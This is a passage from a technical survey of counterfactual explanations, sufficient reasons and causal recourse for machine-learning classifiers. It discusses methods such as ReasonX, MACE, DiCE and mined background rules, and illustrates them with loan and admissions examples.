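The distances for ReasonX have a more basic weakness because they are measured to the surrogate's decision boundary, which may differ from XGBoost's. If the surrogate requires a capital gain above 5,119 dollars and XGBoost requires 5,200, the nearest example, at 5,119.01, would satisfy the surrogate but not XGBoost.

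The risk is probably greater than a fidelity of 0.921 suggests, because that average includes many people whom any reasonable model would classify the same way. The two models are most likely to disagree about borderline cases, and minimising the distance always produces a borderline case.

ReasonX can estimate the risk by sampling. For a contrastive rule, it draws 10,000 points from the region the rule describes and runs the black box on each one. The share that receives the desired decision is the rule's estimated fidelity. ReasonX draws the points with the Hit-and-Run algorithm, which starts inside the region, picks a random direction, moves to a random point on that line within the region, and repeats. In one example with XGBoost, a rule's estimated fidelity was 0.9982.

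The method works only if the rule fixes every category and sets bounds on every numerical feature. Otherwise, ReasonX reports fidelity as unavailable. The sampling also treats all points in the region as equally likely. For a rule that covers ages 20 to 90 and up to 99 working hours a week, it draws 90-year-olds who work 99 hours as often as 40-year-olds who work 40, so the estimate may not hold for real applicants.

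A single query to the black box shows whether it would accept a given example, so a bank could check each piece of advice before sending it. However, the comparison with DiCE reports only the surrogate's overall fidelity, not how many of ReasonX's nearest examples XGBoost would have accepted. Without that count, the table cannot show which program gives nearer advice that works.

DiCE avoids this problem by querying the model itself, but its search can also fail. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that on average 96 to 99 percent of DiCE's examples for the Adult Income dataset received the other decision. On a hospital triage dataset, the figure ranged from 68 to 99 percent.

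A local surrogate, trained only on cases similar to the applicant's, can be more accurate, but it may add constraints that nobody chose. In the experiments with ReasonX, State and colleagues created these cases by varying the numerical features and keeping all others, including education, fixed. The resulting trees could not learn the effect of a different education, so education was in effect unchangeable, even though people can go back to school.

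### Solvers that use the model itself

Other methods apply constraints without a surrogate, at the cost of handling fewer kinds of model. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, deal with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and compare the sum with a threshold. Many credit scores work this way. Their program looks for the cheapest action $a$ that changes the decision:

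$$\min_a\ \mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

The set $A(x)$ contains the actions open to a person with features $x$. None of these actions changes an unchangeable feature. Some features are unchangeable only for certain people. For example, whether someone has a PhD can change only if they don't yet have one. In the experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action or prove that none exists.

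Such a proof is valuable because it shows that a person has no way to obtain a better decision from the model. But the proof depends on the limits in $A(x)$. If a developer assumes that nobody can raise their income by more than 10 percent, the program may certify that an applicant has no options when a 15 percent raise would change the decision. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend loose limits. Unrealistic actions may then appear, but their high cost makes them easy to spot.

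*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) presents MACE, a method that also covers decision trees, random forests and small neural networks. MACE translates the model, the distance and the constraints into logical formulas. A solver then determines whether any instance gets the other decision, meets the constraints and lies within a distance δ of the original. Distances range from 0 to 1, so MACE starts with δ = 0.5, then tries 0.25 if such an instance exists and 0.75 if not. Ten rounds of halving narrow the smallest possible distance to within 0.001. MACE returns the closest example it found, along with a distance below which the solver has proved that no permitted example exists.

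This guarantee holds for the real model, whereas ReasonX cannot offer such a guarantee when it uses a surrogate. However, the method is slower for larger models because the formulas grow with the model. The neural networks in the experiments had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and Karimi and colleagues leave larger models for future work.

### What a constraint can hide

Karimi and colleagues also measured how a constraint that rules out impossible changes affects the distance to the nearest contrastive example. They trained a random forest on Adult Income and searched for the nearest contrastive examples for 500 people with a low predicted income. Under the L1 norm, 20.4 percent of the examples changed the person's age, and a substantial portion of these changes made the person younger. They then repeated the search for these people with age held fixed, and the distance to the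 nearest example rose by 100.3 percent on average.

The result depends heavily on the measure of distance. Under the L∞ norm, which counts only the largest change, 84.4 percent of the examples altered age. Changing age does not increase the distance under this norm as long as another feature changes more, so minimizing the distance does not discourage changes to age.

Karimi and colleagues take the increase in distance as a sign that the forest's predictions depend strongly on age. Someone who received only the constrained example would see a more demanding set of changes, with no indication that an older applicant could have faced easier ones. An auditor can find this out by running the search with and without the constraint and comparing the results.

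State and colleagues reverse the constraint to look for discrimination directly. They hold every feature fixed except a sensitive one, such as sex, and check whether changing it alone can flip the prediction. This was possible for 6.9 percent of 1,000 people with the depth-3 surrogate for XGBoost and 4.8 percent with the depth-5 surrogate, so the result depends partly on the choice of surrogate. Changing race alone never flipped a prediction. The model could still be racially biased, because the test ignores proxies, which are features such as postcode that can stand in for race.

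### Limits and missing answers

An explainer enforces only the constraints someone has written down. In one of Karimi and colleagues' examples, a model predicts that a borrower named John will default next month. The constraints cover his age, sex and marital status, but not his education. One suggestion is to clear his latest bill, pay 390 dollars and hold a graduate degree. Karimi and colleagues interpret this as advice to provide proof of a degree, which helps only if he already has one.

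ReasonX also requires the knowledge to be linear. A limit on body mass index is not linear if both height and weight can change, but it is linear for an adult whose height is fixed. An either-or condition, such as "a full-time job or a guarantor", does not fit a single list of conditions that must all hold, so the user may have to run a separate query for each alternative. When several combinations of categories are equally near, ReasonX returns only one of them for each path. State and colleagues have not yet tested how easily people can express what they know in this form.

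All these methods require a table in which each column has a meaning. A constraint such as "age cannot decrease" has no direct equivalent for a photograph, where the features are pixels. State and colleagues suggest that a program could first identify meaningful concepts in an image and then apply constraints to them.

Sometimes a search returns nothing, and what this means depends on the method.

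| Method | Models it explains | What a missing answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ustun and colleagues | linear classifiers | no permitted action changes the decision |
| MACE | trees, forests, logistic regression, small neural networks | no permitted example exists |
| DiCE | most models for tables | the search failed, but an example may exist |
| ReasonX on a surrogate | most models for tables | the surrogate has no such example, but the model may |

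ReasonX may return no answer for several reasons. The user's constraints may conflict with each other or with every path to the desired decision. The surrogate may classify the original instance differently from the black box, which leaves no refusal to explain. The user may also have required more confidence than any path offers. On a set of German credit records, local surrogates matched the black box's decision in 95.2 percent of cases but produced contrastive rules for only 65 percent of applicants. State and colleagues attribute the missing rules to another cause, artificial neighbours so similar to the applicant that none received the other decision.

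These causes call for different responses. If the constraints are accurate and the model gives the applicant no way to change the decision, she should know that, and the bank may need to reconsider its model. If the surrogate caused the failure, she has learned nothing about her chances. Removing the constraints one at a time helps to tell the cases apart. If there is still no answer without any constraints, the cause is the surrogate or the required confidence.

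## Excluding impossible cases from proofs of why a decision was made

A contrastive example shows one way a decision could have been different, while a sufficient reason identifies a few features whose values guarantee the decision. This guarantee covers every combination of values for the other features, including some combinations that cannot exist.

### Sufficient reasons and contrast sets

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, illustrate sufficient reasons with a model for college admissions. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one further condition: an earlier application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. His admission has two sufficient reasons. One is that he passed the exam and has applied before, and the other is that he passed the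 exam and has work experience. Either pair guarantees admission whatever his other features, and neither feature in a pair would be enough alone.

In symbols, a set of features $R$ is sufficient for the decision on an instance $v$ if

$$\forall x:\ \bigwedge_{i\in R}(x_i=v_i)\ \rightarrow\ f(x)=f(v)$$

A set of features $R$ is a sufficient reason for the decision on $v$ if every instance $x$ that agrees with $v$ on those features gets the same decision, and this is no longer true if any feature is removed from $R$.

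The contrastive counterpart is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision, or a contrast set for short. Greg has two of these as well. The model would reject him if he had failed the exam, or if he had neither applied before nor worked. A set $S$ allows the decision to change if

$$\exists x:\ \bigwedge_{i\notin S}(x_i=v_i)\ \wedge\ f(x)\neq f(v)$$

so at least one instance that agrees with $v$ on everything outside $S$ gets another decision. Every contrast set shares a feature with every sufficient reason, because a change that left some sufficient reason intact could not alter the decision. Programs use this link to derive one kind of set from the other.

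Background knowledge enters as a condition $\varphi$ that every possible instance meets. The two formulas become

$$\forall x:\ \bigwedge_{i\in R}(x_i=v_i)\wedge\varphi(x)\ \rightarrow\ f(x)=f(v)$$

$$\exists x:\ \bigwedge_{i\notin S}(x_i=v_i)\wedge\varphi(x)\ \wedge\ f(x)\neq f(v)$$

Excluding impossible cases makes the condition for a sufficient reason easier to satisfy, because it covers fewer instances, so a sufficient reason may need fewer features. The condition for a contrast set becomes harder to satisfy, because the instance in which the decision changed may be an impossible one, so a contrast set may need more features. Yu and colleagues prove that every sufficient reason found without constraints contains one that is valid with them, and that every contrast set found with constraints contains one that is valid without them.

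The proofs assume that the instance meets the constraints, but it may not if a program mined them from data. Suppose a program has mined the false rule that no woman holds a senior post, and then has to explain a loan decision about a woman who does. No permitted instance is both female and senior, so the first formula holds trivially for these two features. Being female and senior would then count as sufficient both for granting her the loan and for refusing it.

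### Students and husbands

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) treats a model as undefined for impossible instances. In the paper's example, a company uses a model to choose which computer science graduates to interview, based on whether they took courses in probability, logic, artificial intelligence and knowledge representation. The school requires every student to take probability or logic. Students must also take probability before artificial intelligence, and either artificial intelligence or logic before knowledge representation.

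The model selects one graduate who took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic or knowledge representation. If the program ignores the school's rules, the only sufficient reason is that she took both courses and did not take logic. If it uses the rules, the reason no longer needs to include probability, because anyone who took artificial intelligence must also have taken probability. For another graduate, who took logic and knowledge representation, the rules reduce the reason from both courses to knowledge representation alone. The model would reject someone who had taken only knowledge representation, but the rules don't allow a student to do that.

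Gorji and Rubin show that counting impossible instances as rejected produces the longest reasons of all, because each reason must then also prove that the instance is possible.

The example from Yu and colleagues also covers contrast sets. It uses a decision list, a series of rules in which the first one that applies determines the output. This list predicts whether someone earns at least 50,000 dollars a year:

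1. If the person is married, predict a high income.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not recorded as a husband, predict a low income.
3. Otherwise, predict a high income.

The person is a separated man who lives outside a family, so the second rule applies. The sufficient reason consists of his marital status, family relationship and sex. If we add the mined rule that every man who lives outside a family is separated, his family relationship and sex determine his marital status, so the reason shrinks to those two features.

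Without the mined rule, marital status alone is a contrast set, because the list predicts a high income for the same man if he is married. But the mined rule excludes married men living outside a family. He would also have to become a husband to get the other prediction, so the contrast set grows to marital status and relationship. This set is minimal only with a second rule, that every husband is married. Without that second rule, changing the relationship alone could produce a separated husband, for whom the list also predicts a high income.

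An unmarried man who lives alone breaks the first mined rule, but the shorter reason still holds for him because the list predicts a low income for him too. The reason would fail only for a married man who lives outside a family. An explanation that relies on a false rule can therefore still be correct for most of the people who break that rule.

### Finding the rules and reporting their use

Yu and colleagues mine such rules with a MaxSAT solver, a program that finds a solution meeting all the required logical conditions and as many of the desirable ones as possible. They remove the column with the decisions, pick a value of one feature, such as "husband", and treat it as the decision to predict from the other columns. The rule must agree with every training record, and shorter rules are preferable. The solver might return "if married and male, then husband". The researchers then forbid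 that rule and run the solver again, until no rules remain or they reach a limit. They repeat this for every value of every feature.

Many of the rules would be duplicates. For example, "if married and male, then husband" is logically equivalent to both "if male and not a husband, then not married" and "if married and not a husband, then female". The program stores all three as one statement, "a person is unmarried, not male, or a husband", and blocks the other versions.

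Most mined rules play no part in any given explanation. To find those that do, the program first checks whether the sufficient reason holds without any rules. If it doesn't, the program removes the rules one at a time, restoring a rule only if the reason no longer holds without it. Every rule in the remaining set is needed. A person can read this set and reject the explanation if a rule looks wrong, which is an important safeguard because nobody could review every mined rule.

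### How much the explanations changed

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 24 public datasets. They divided numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions of the datasets, and trained on 80 percent of the records in each. They explained decision lists, boosted trees from XGBoost, and binarised neural networks, whose weights take only two values. For each test record, the program listed up to 20 of the smallest sufficient reasons and contrast sets, with and without mined rules of at most five conditions. The table gives the average size of the smallest ones for two datasets, Adult Income and a set of lending records.

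| Dataset and model | Sufficient reason, no rules | With rules | Contrast set, no rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Adult, boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Adult, neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Lending, decision list | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Lending, neural network | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

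In some datasets the change was much larger. For one neural network, the smallest sufficient reason fell from 17 features to 2. The largest increase in a contrast set, for boosted trees, was from 1 feature to 15. The average of 1.00 for decision lists means that without rules, changing a single feature was always enough to alter the prediction. With rules, many of those changes described people unlike anyone in the training data.

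A reason with three features is presumably easier to read than one with seven, but the experiment did not test this with readers. The mined rules are highly accurate, but a guarantee that depends on several of them can fail for people who are exceptions to any one of them. The experiment measured how accurate the rules were, but not how often the shortened reasons held for real people in the test data.

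### Testing LIME, SHAP and Anchor

The same programs can check explanations from other methods. For LIME and SHAP, Yu and colleagues kept the features that these methods scored as supporting the decision. They also tested Anchor, which returns a rule under which the prediction stays the same for nearly all sampled cases. A solver then checked whether each explanation's features guaranteed the decision, first over all combinations of feature values and then only over those that the mined rules permit.

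| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1% | 38.3 → 60.6% | 8.2 → 47.9% |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7% | 72.9 → 93.8% | 58.9 → 95.0% |
| Anchor | 24.0 → 73.9% | 13.9 → 73.0% | 6.6 → 70.1% |

Both tests use the same explanations, so the increase comes entirely from the second test's fairer standard. In the first test, a single counterexample makes an explanation count as wrong, even if the counterexample is impossible, such as a married man who is not a husband. Earlier studies that checked all combinations probably overstated how unreliable these methods are.

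The test is still weak evidence of which method is best, because adding features to an explanation can only make it more likely to pass, and an explanation that listed every feature would always pass. The correct explanations from all three methods were usually much longer than necessary, so SHAP's high score may be due partly to the number of features it selects. LIME and SHAP also do not claim to offer this kind of guarantee.

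### Reasons that the model ignores

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, raise an objection to the whole approach, which is that it can count an input the model ignores as a sufficient reason for a decision. Suppose a model has two inputs, $f_1$ and $f_2$, but uses only $f_1$, giving a positive decision whenever $f_1=0$. Suppose also that $f_2=0$ forces $f_1=0$. Every possible instance with $f_2=0$ then gets a positive decision, so $f_2=0$ counts as a sufficient reason.

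For example, a bank's model might grant a loan to everyone without a mortgage. The data also record who owns a home, but the model does not use this information. Nobody in this example has a mortgage without owning a home, so everyone who does not own a home gets a loan, and "does not own a home" becomes a sufficient reason for granting one. But an applicant who read this reason would conclude that the bank looks at home ownership, and might even suspect it of favouring tenants. Researchers disagree over feature attributions in a similar way.

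Yu and colleagues give an even stranger counterexample, though only to make a technical point. A model gives a positive decision if at least two of three features are 1. An instance has the values 1, 1 and 0, and we know that whenever the third feature is 0, the other two are 1. The third feature's value of 0 is then a sufficient reason by itself for the positive decision. If this were a loan decision, an applicant who passed two checks and failed the third would learn that failing the third was enough to get the loan, even though a failed check counts against her in the model.

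Cooper and Amgoud also describe redundant reasons. If a model gives a positive decision to anyone who is female or pregnant, then being female and being pregnant are each sufficient reasons for a pregnant woman's decision, but the second is redundant because everyone who is pregnant in this example is a woman. The number of redundant reasons can be very large. For example, a model might have 21 features but use only the last, which is 1 exactly when at least ten of the others are 1. For an instance in which every feature is 1, any ten of the first 20 features form a sufficient reason. There are 184,756 such reasons, and none of them includes the only feature the model uses.

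### Preferring reasons that cover more cases

Their solution compares the coverage of each reason, which is the set of possible instances it applies to. A program discards a reason if another valid one covers all the same instances and more. In the bank example, "no mortgage" covers tenants and owners who have paid off their homes, whereas "does not own a home" covers only the tenants, so the program discards the second reason. It also discards pregnancy in favour of being female, and all 184,756 groups of ten in favour of the last feature.

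This works in all of their examples, but coverage does not measure what the model uses. If two features always have the same value, reasons based on either one cover the same instances. The strictest version of the method then keeps one of them, but the definition does not ensure that it is the one the model uses.

Coverage can favour a feature that the model ignores. Imagine a model that grants a loan to anyone with a salary or a pension. The data also include a column that the model doesn't use, "regular income", which is "yes" exactly when the person has a salary, a pension or both. For an applicant with a salary, both "has a salary" and "has a regular income" are sufficient reasons for the loan. The second covers more people, so the method keeps it and discards the first. The broader reason describes a pattern in the model's decisions rather than the information the model used to make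 them, though many readers might prefer it.

The proof by Yu and colleagues suggests a simpler safeguard. A program can first find a sufficient reason without any constraints. Such a reason never includes a feature that the model ignores, because the other features would guarantee the decision without it. The program can then apply the constraints and remove features that are no longer needed. For the applicant with a salary, this returns "has a salary". This method does not remove redundant reasons, so a pregnant woman could still be told that the model's decision was due to her pregnancy. But it ensures that constraints can only shorten an explanation, so they never add features that the model ignores. The experiments on Adult Income did not use this safeguard, so some of the reasons, which averaged 3.65 features, may include features that the decision list ignores.

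Gorji and Rubin had considered preferring reasons with greater coverage but decided against it. In one of their case studies, a decision tree predicts how patients recover from a head injury, using data that divide patients into seven age groups. Under the constraint that each patient belongs to exactly one group, there are two sufficient reasons for the prediction for a patient in group 1. Both include the same two examination findings. The shorter reason adds that the patient is in group 1. The longer one adds that the patient is in neither group 6 nor group 7, so it also applies to patients in groups 2 to 5. A rule based on coverage would discard the shorter reason. Gorji and Rubin return both, since whether brevity or generality is better depends on what the reader wants.

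Comparing coverage also makes the computation harder. To test whether a reason is sufficient, a program already has to rule out a counterexample among all combinations of the remaining features. This problem is co-NP-complete, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. To compare coverage, the program must also rule out every better rival, and testing each rival is also hard. Cooper and Amgoud prove that the combined task is complete for $\Pi_2^P$, a class one level above co-NP.

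They therefore offer a version that takes less computation and checks reasons only against a sample of instances, such as the training data. With $m$ instances and $n$ features, a program can find a coverage-based reason in a number of steps at most proportional to $m^2n^2$. The program needs only the model's outputs for the sample, so it also works for a black box.

Explanations of different decisions may contradict each other if they are checked only against a sample of instances. Suppose a model classifies animals, and the sample includes a mouse and an eagle but no platypus. The program could explain that the mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young with milk, and that the eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two reasons would require opposite classifications for it. Reasons checked against all possible instances cannot conflict in this way.

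### Constraints inside a decision tree

Many constraints follow from how a decision tree divides up its features and don't depend on doubtful facts about people. In *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) consider a tree that grants a loan to anyone who earns at least 40,000 dollars, or who earns at least 30,000 and has repaid an earlier loan. A program that treats these as three separate yes-or-no conditions allows for an applicant who earns at least 40,000 but less than 30,000.

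Bob earns 20,000 dollars and has repaid a loan. Without further information, the program could output that he only needs to change whether he earns more than 40,000. He would then have to earn more than 40,000 and less than 30,000, which is impossible. Adding the constraint that anyone who meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one rules out this answer. The remaining contrast set consists of the lower threshold, so Bob needs to earn at least 30,000.

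Sufficient reasons are also more useful when they are stated using the tree's own conditions. Alice, who earns 45,000 and has repaid a loan, would otherwise learn that she got the loan because her income is 45,000. With the tree's conditions, one reason is that she earns at least 40,000, so she can also see how far her income could fall without affecting the decision.

Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues then work out how constraints affect the difficulty of finding explanations for a decision tree. In the table, "fast" means a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means none exists unless P = NP.

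| Task | No constraints | Any constraints | Constraints on pairs of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one sufficient reason | fast | hard | fast |
| Find a sufficient reason with the fewest conditions | hard | hard | hard |
| Find one contrast set | fast | hard | fast |
| List all contrast sets | fast | no polynomial-time method | fast |

With arbitrary constraints, finding even one sufficient reason is hard for a tree with a single split, so the difficulty comes from the background knowledge, not from the model. Constraints that link only two conditions at a time don't cause this difficulty. These include all constraints between numerical thresholds and the rule that a person cannot belong to two categories at once. But the requirement that a person belong to one of three or more listed categories links all of them. With this requirement, one contrast set is still fast to find, but the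 number of contrast sets can grow exponentially.

Like ReasonX, the PyXAI package for tree-based models can derive such constraints from each feature's type, and experts can supply others (*Theories*).

### Mined rules in later work

There is little later research on constraints of this kind. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (November 2026) reviews extensions of sufficient reasons and lists only three works on background knowledge, by Gorji and Rubin, Cooper and Amgoud, and Yu and colleagues.

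The most direct follow-up is *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025), which mines the training data for rules without exceptions. The method changes the model so that it always obeys the rules that predict the decision, and uses the rules that relate features to each other as constraints on the explanations. Changing the model slightly improved the predictions of random forests on 12 of 13 datasets, but the explanations then describe the modified model rather than the original.

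Audemard and colleagues compared the length of sufficient reasons for random forests with and without up to 100,000 mined rules. They used a fast method that looks for conditions sufficient for a majority of the trees to reach the decision, so the reasons may include a few unnecessary conditions. The average reduction in length ranged from zero to 96.7 percent across 13 datasets and was below 8 percent on six of them.

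The largest reductions are somewhat suspect. Five datasets had fewer than four records per feature, including three with 130 to 146 records and 249 features each. Reasons for these five became 30 to 97 percent shorter. Only one of the other eight datasets had a reduction above 20 percent. With so few records, many rules hold by accident, and any of them can shorten a reason. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending with 6,172 records and 11 features, the reduction was 7.4 percent with up to 100,000 rules and zero with up to 10,000.

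The test could not have revealed this problem, because Audemard and colleagues discarded every test instance that broke a mined constraint before measuring the explanations. Those are the instances for which a shortened reason might have been wrong.

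## Using causal and natural laws to work out what a change brings about

Advice needs laws that predict what else will change when a person follows it, as well as constraints that rule out some altered instances. The constraint "a heater cannot cool a room" only excludes instances. The law "each degree of heating warms the water by one degree" also lets a program predict that turning the heater up by 5 degrees will make the water 5 degrees warmer.

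The two are easy to confuse because one equation can serve both purposes. Suppose people save 30 cents of every extra dollar they earn. As a constraint on an altered instance, this becomes

$$\text{savings}'-\text{savings}=0.3\times(\text{salary}'-\text{salary})$$

A solver that enforces this equation accepts a raise of 10,000 dollars together with 3,000 more in savings. But it rejects a gift of 3,000 dollars unless the applicant's salary also rises by 10,000. The equation links the two amounts but doesn't represent the direction of cause and effect: a raise increases savings, but a gift doesn't increase salary.

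### A raise that also increases savings

A causal model records the direction. It has one equation for each feature, which gives the feature's value as a result of its causes and of factors that nobody has observed. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a loan example with the equation

$$\text{savings}:=0.3\times\text{salary}+U$$

The sign := means that the right side determines the left. $U$ stands for everything else that affects this person's savings, such as an inheritance or an expensive hobby.

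The bank in the example grants a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches 225,000 dollars. The applicant earns 75,000 and has saved 25,000, which gives her a score of 200,000. If nothing else changes, she needs either a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000.

A program can work out what a raise of 10,000 would do in three steps, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Infer the unobserved factors. Salary accounts for 0.3 × 75,000 = 22,500 of her savings, so $U$ is 2,500.
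2. Impose the change. The program sets her salary to 85,000 and keeps $U$ as it is. If the model listed causes of salary, the program would disconnect salary from them.
3. Recompute the effects. Her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

Her new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so the raise is just enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the score directly and another 1.5 through savings, so raising the score by the 25,000 she needs takes a raise of 25,000 / 2.5 = 10,000 dollars. The paper gives this raise as 14 percent, but it is 13.3 percent.

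The equation leaves out time, so it is awkward to take literally. Someone who saves 30 percent of a salary of 75,000 puts aside 22,500 a year, so this applicant would have the missing 5,000 in under three months without a raise. The equation makes more sense as a typical relation between people's salaries and their balances.

### Searching for an action

Like Ustun and colleagues, Karimi and colleagues look for the smallest action that changes the decision. But they use the three steps to work out the person's resulting features, rather than simply adding the action to the current ones. Only what the person does counts towards the size of the action, so the 3,000 in extra savings that follows from the raise is left out. Each change is divided by the range of its feature, which makes saving another 5,000 about twice as large an action as getting the raise. A search that ignores the causal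 link still recommends the savings, because it puts the required raise at 25,000.

Advice can also be useless if it ignores the effects of the change it recommends. In another example from the paper, a farming team wants a better rice harvest and is told that a higher field would provide it. But higher ground is colder, and the model may predict no improvement once the lower temperature is included. Karimi and colleagues prove that, apart from rare exceptions, changing only the features listed in a contrastive example produces that example if and only if those features affect no others.

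Holding a feature fixed can exclude changes that would actually happen. Nobody can directly choose a higher credit score, so a developer might add the constraint that the score stays the same, but the score may well increase after a pay raise. A causal model can distinguish a feature that never changes, such as race, from one that changes only through its causes, such as a credit score.

The researchers tested their method on German credit records, using an extended version of MACE and causal equations estimated by linear regression. One 32-year-old man had asked for 1,938 dollars over 24 months, and the model rated him as a risky customer. The nearest contrastive example was the same application at the age of 38. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for 800 dollars less, which by the estimated equations would also shorten the repayment to 22 months. Across 50 people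 with a poor rating, advice based on the nearest contrastive example required on average 39 percent more effort for a logistic regression and 65 percent more for a decision tree.

The causal method minimises the same cost that the test compares, so it was bound to do at least as well, and only the size of the gap is informative. The comparison also treats the estimated equations as true, so it gives no evidence about whether real applicants who followed the advice would get their loans.

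### If the 0.3 is wrong

The advice to seek a raise of 10,000 assumes that 30% of the raise ends up in savings. The table shows what happens to the applicant if the true share is different.

| True effect of one dollar of salary on savings | Savings after a raise of 10,000 | Score | Raise she really needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 24,000 | 205,000 | 50,000 |
| 0 | 25,000 | 210,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.2 | 27,000 | 220,000 | 12,500 |
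| 0.3 | 28,000 | 225,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.4 | 29,000 | 230,000 | 8,334 |

If the model overestimates the effect, she gets her raise but the bank refuses her the loan again. If it underestimates the effect, she gets the loan but works for a larger raise than she needed.

Advice without a causal model amounts to assuming that a raise has no effect on savings, which is cautious as long as raises increase savings. But a better-paid job may require a move to an expensive city, which could reduce them. With an effect of −0.1, even the 25,000 raise that the ordinary contrastive example recommends would leave her at 212,500. With an effect of −0.2, no raise would help, because in the bank's formula the loss in savings would exactly cancel the gain in salary.

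A bank could estimate the effect of salary on savings from its customer records, but a simple estimate may be wrong because older customers tend to earn more and have also had longer to save. Part of the apparent effect of salary would really be an effect of age.

Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that developers rarely know the true causal model, but reply that methods without one also rest on causal assumptions that are harder to see. A later paper, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), takes a probabilistic approach. In the loan example, suppose the true effect is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. A raise of 10,000 then has an even chance of success, while a raise of 12,500 is certain to work, so an applicant might reasonably prefer the larger target.

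Even correct causal advice can give a false impression of the model. An applicant who hears that a raise of 10,000 is enough may wrongly conclude that the bank only requires a salary of 85,000. The bank would still refuse her at that salary if her savings stayed the same. The advice assumes that her savings will grow to 28,000 after the raise. Someone checking the bank's formula for errors needs to see how it responds to salary alone, so it seems sensible to report the expected savings along with the raise.

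### Gifts and greenhouses

In the second of Pearl's steps, the program disconnects the changed feature from its causes, which suits some actions better than others. Suppose the applicant borrows 2,500 from her family. If the program sets her savings to 27,500 and disconnects them from her salary, she also needs a raise of 12,500. But she would presumably still save part of any raise. If the program instead adds the 2,500 and keeps the connection, she needs a raise of only 5,000.

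Karimi and colleagues call the first kind of change a structural intervention and the second an additive one. A farming team that builds a heated greenhouse on a hill makes a structural intervention, since altitude no longer determines the crop's temperature. A developer has to decide which kind applies from knowledge of the action, because the model's equations don't show it.

### Training a generator to respect causes

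Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, keep the search for contrastive examples but change the measure of distance. Features without causes in the model, $U$, still have to stay close to their original values. Every other feature, in the set $V$, has to stay close to the value that its causes predict in the altered instance:

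$$d_{\text{causal}}(x,x')=\sum_{u\in U}d(x_u,x'_u)+\sum_{v\in V}d\bigl(x'_v,\ f_v(\text{causes of }v\text{ in }x')\bigr)$$

In the loan example, a salary of 85,000 predicts savings of 25,500, so the measure ranks that amount above the 28,000 from the three steps. It uses the average relation between salary and savings and leaves out the step of inferring that this applicant has 2,500 more than her salary predicts. Karimi and colleagues criticise this omission.

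They also object that the measure penalises direct changes to any feature that has causes. A gift of 5,000 would count against an example because it moves savings away from the predicted value. The search therefore tends to change features without causes, which are often age, sex or birthplace. Mahajan and colleagues intend some of this. They argue that people can't usually change a feature independently of its causes, and give the example of rent, which cannot exceed income. Where independent change is possible, they suggest treating the feature as one without causes. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) argues instead that the program should disconnect the deliberately changed feature and preserve the causal relations of the others.

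The rent example does not really require the new measure, because a developer can write "rent cannot exceed income" as an ordinary constraint that excludes certain cases. The measure also pulls everyone's rent towards the average for their income.

Since developers seldom know the exact equations, Mahajan and colleagues offer two simpler versions. The first penalises examples that break a known rule, for instance by lowering a person's age, or fits a straight line with a positive slope where one feature is known to increase another. The second learns from people who label examples as feasible or infeasible. It uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an instance into a few numbers and builds a new instance from them. After initial training, the researchers train the network further so that its examples resemble those labelled feasible and differ from those labelled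 infeasible.

They compared these methods with CEM, an earlier method that keeps its examples close to the training data. In a test on artificial data where a third feature always grows with the first two, CEM scored zero for following this rule. The scoring was harsh because it combined how often the third feature rose with the others and how often it fell with them, and failing completely at either gives a zero. In data simulated from a causal model of Sangiovese grapes, where more sprouts lead to more bunches, CEM scored about 40 percent.

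It also scored around 40 percent on records from Adult Income, where the rules were that age cannot fall and that more education takes more years. The researchers had selected records in which high earners tended to be younger, so staying close to the data encouraged lowering a person's age. Their own methods did better on all three datasets, though a different version did best on each. With 100 labelled examples, the version that learns from labels respected the age rule in nearly 80 percent of cases.

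These tests measure how well the examples follow the same rules that the methods were trained to follow. An example can follow those rules and still change a person's race, as one set in the paper shows. The original instance is a 41-year-old single man with a blue-collar job whose race is recorded as "other". Six examples from two of the new methods made him three to six years older, which the rules allow, but all six also made him white and married, with a white-collar job. CEM left his race, marital status and job unchanged, but twice gave him a master's degree without making him older.

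### Water in a cold room

How an explainer should use a natural law depends on whether the law is part of the model or part of the background knowledge. In the cup-of-water example from State and colleagues, the water is liquid if the room temperature plus the degrees added by the heater comes to between 0 and 100 °C. In a room at −10 °C, the heater must therefore add between 10 and 110 degrees. One line of the paper gives the upper limit as 100, but adding 105 degrees brings the water to 95 °C, at which it is still liquid.

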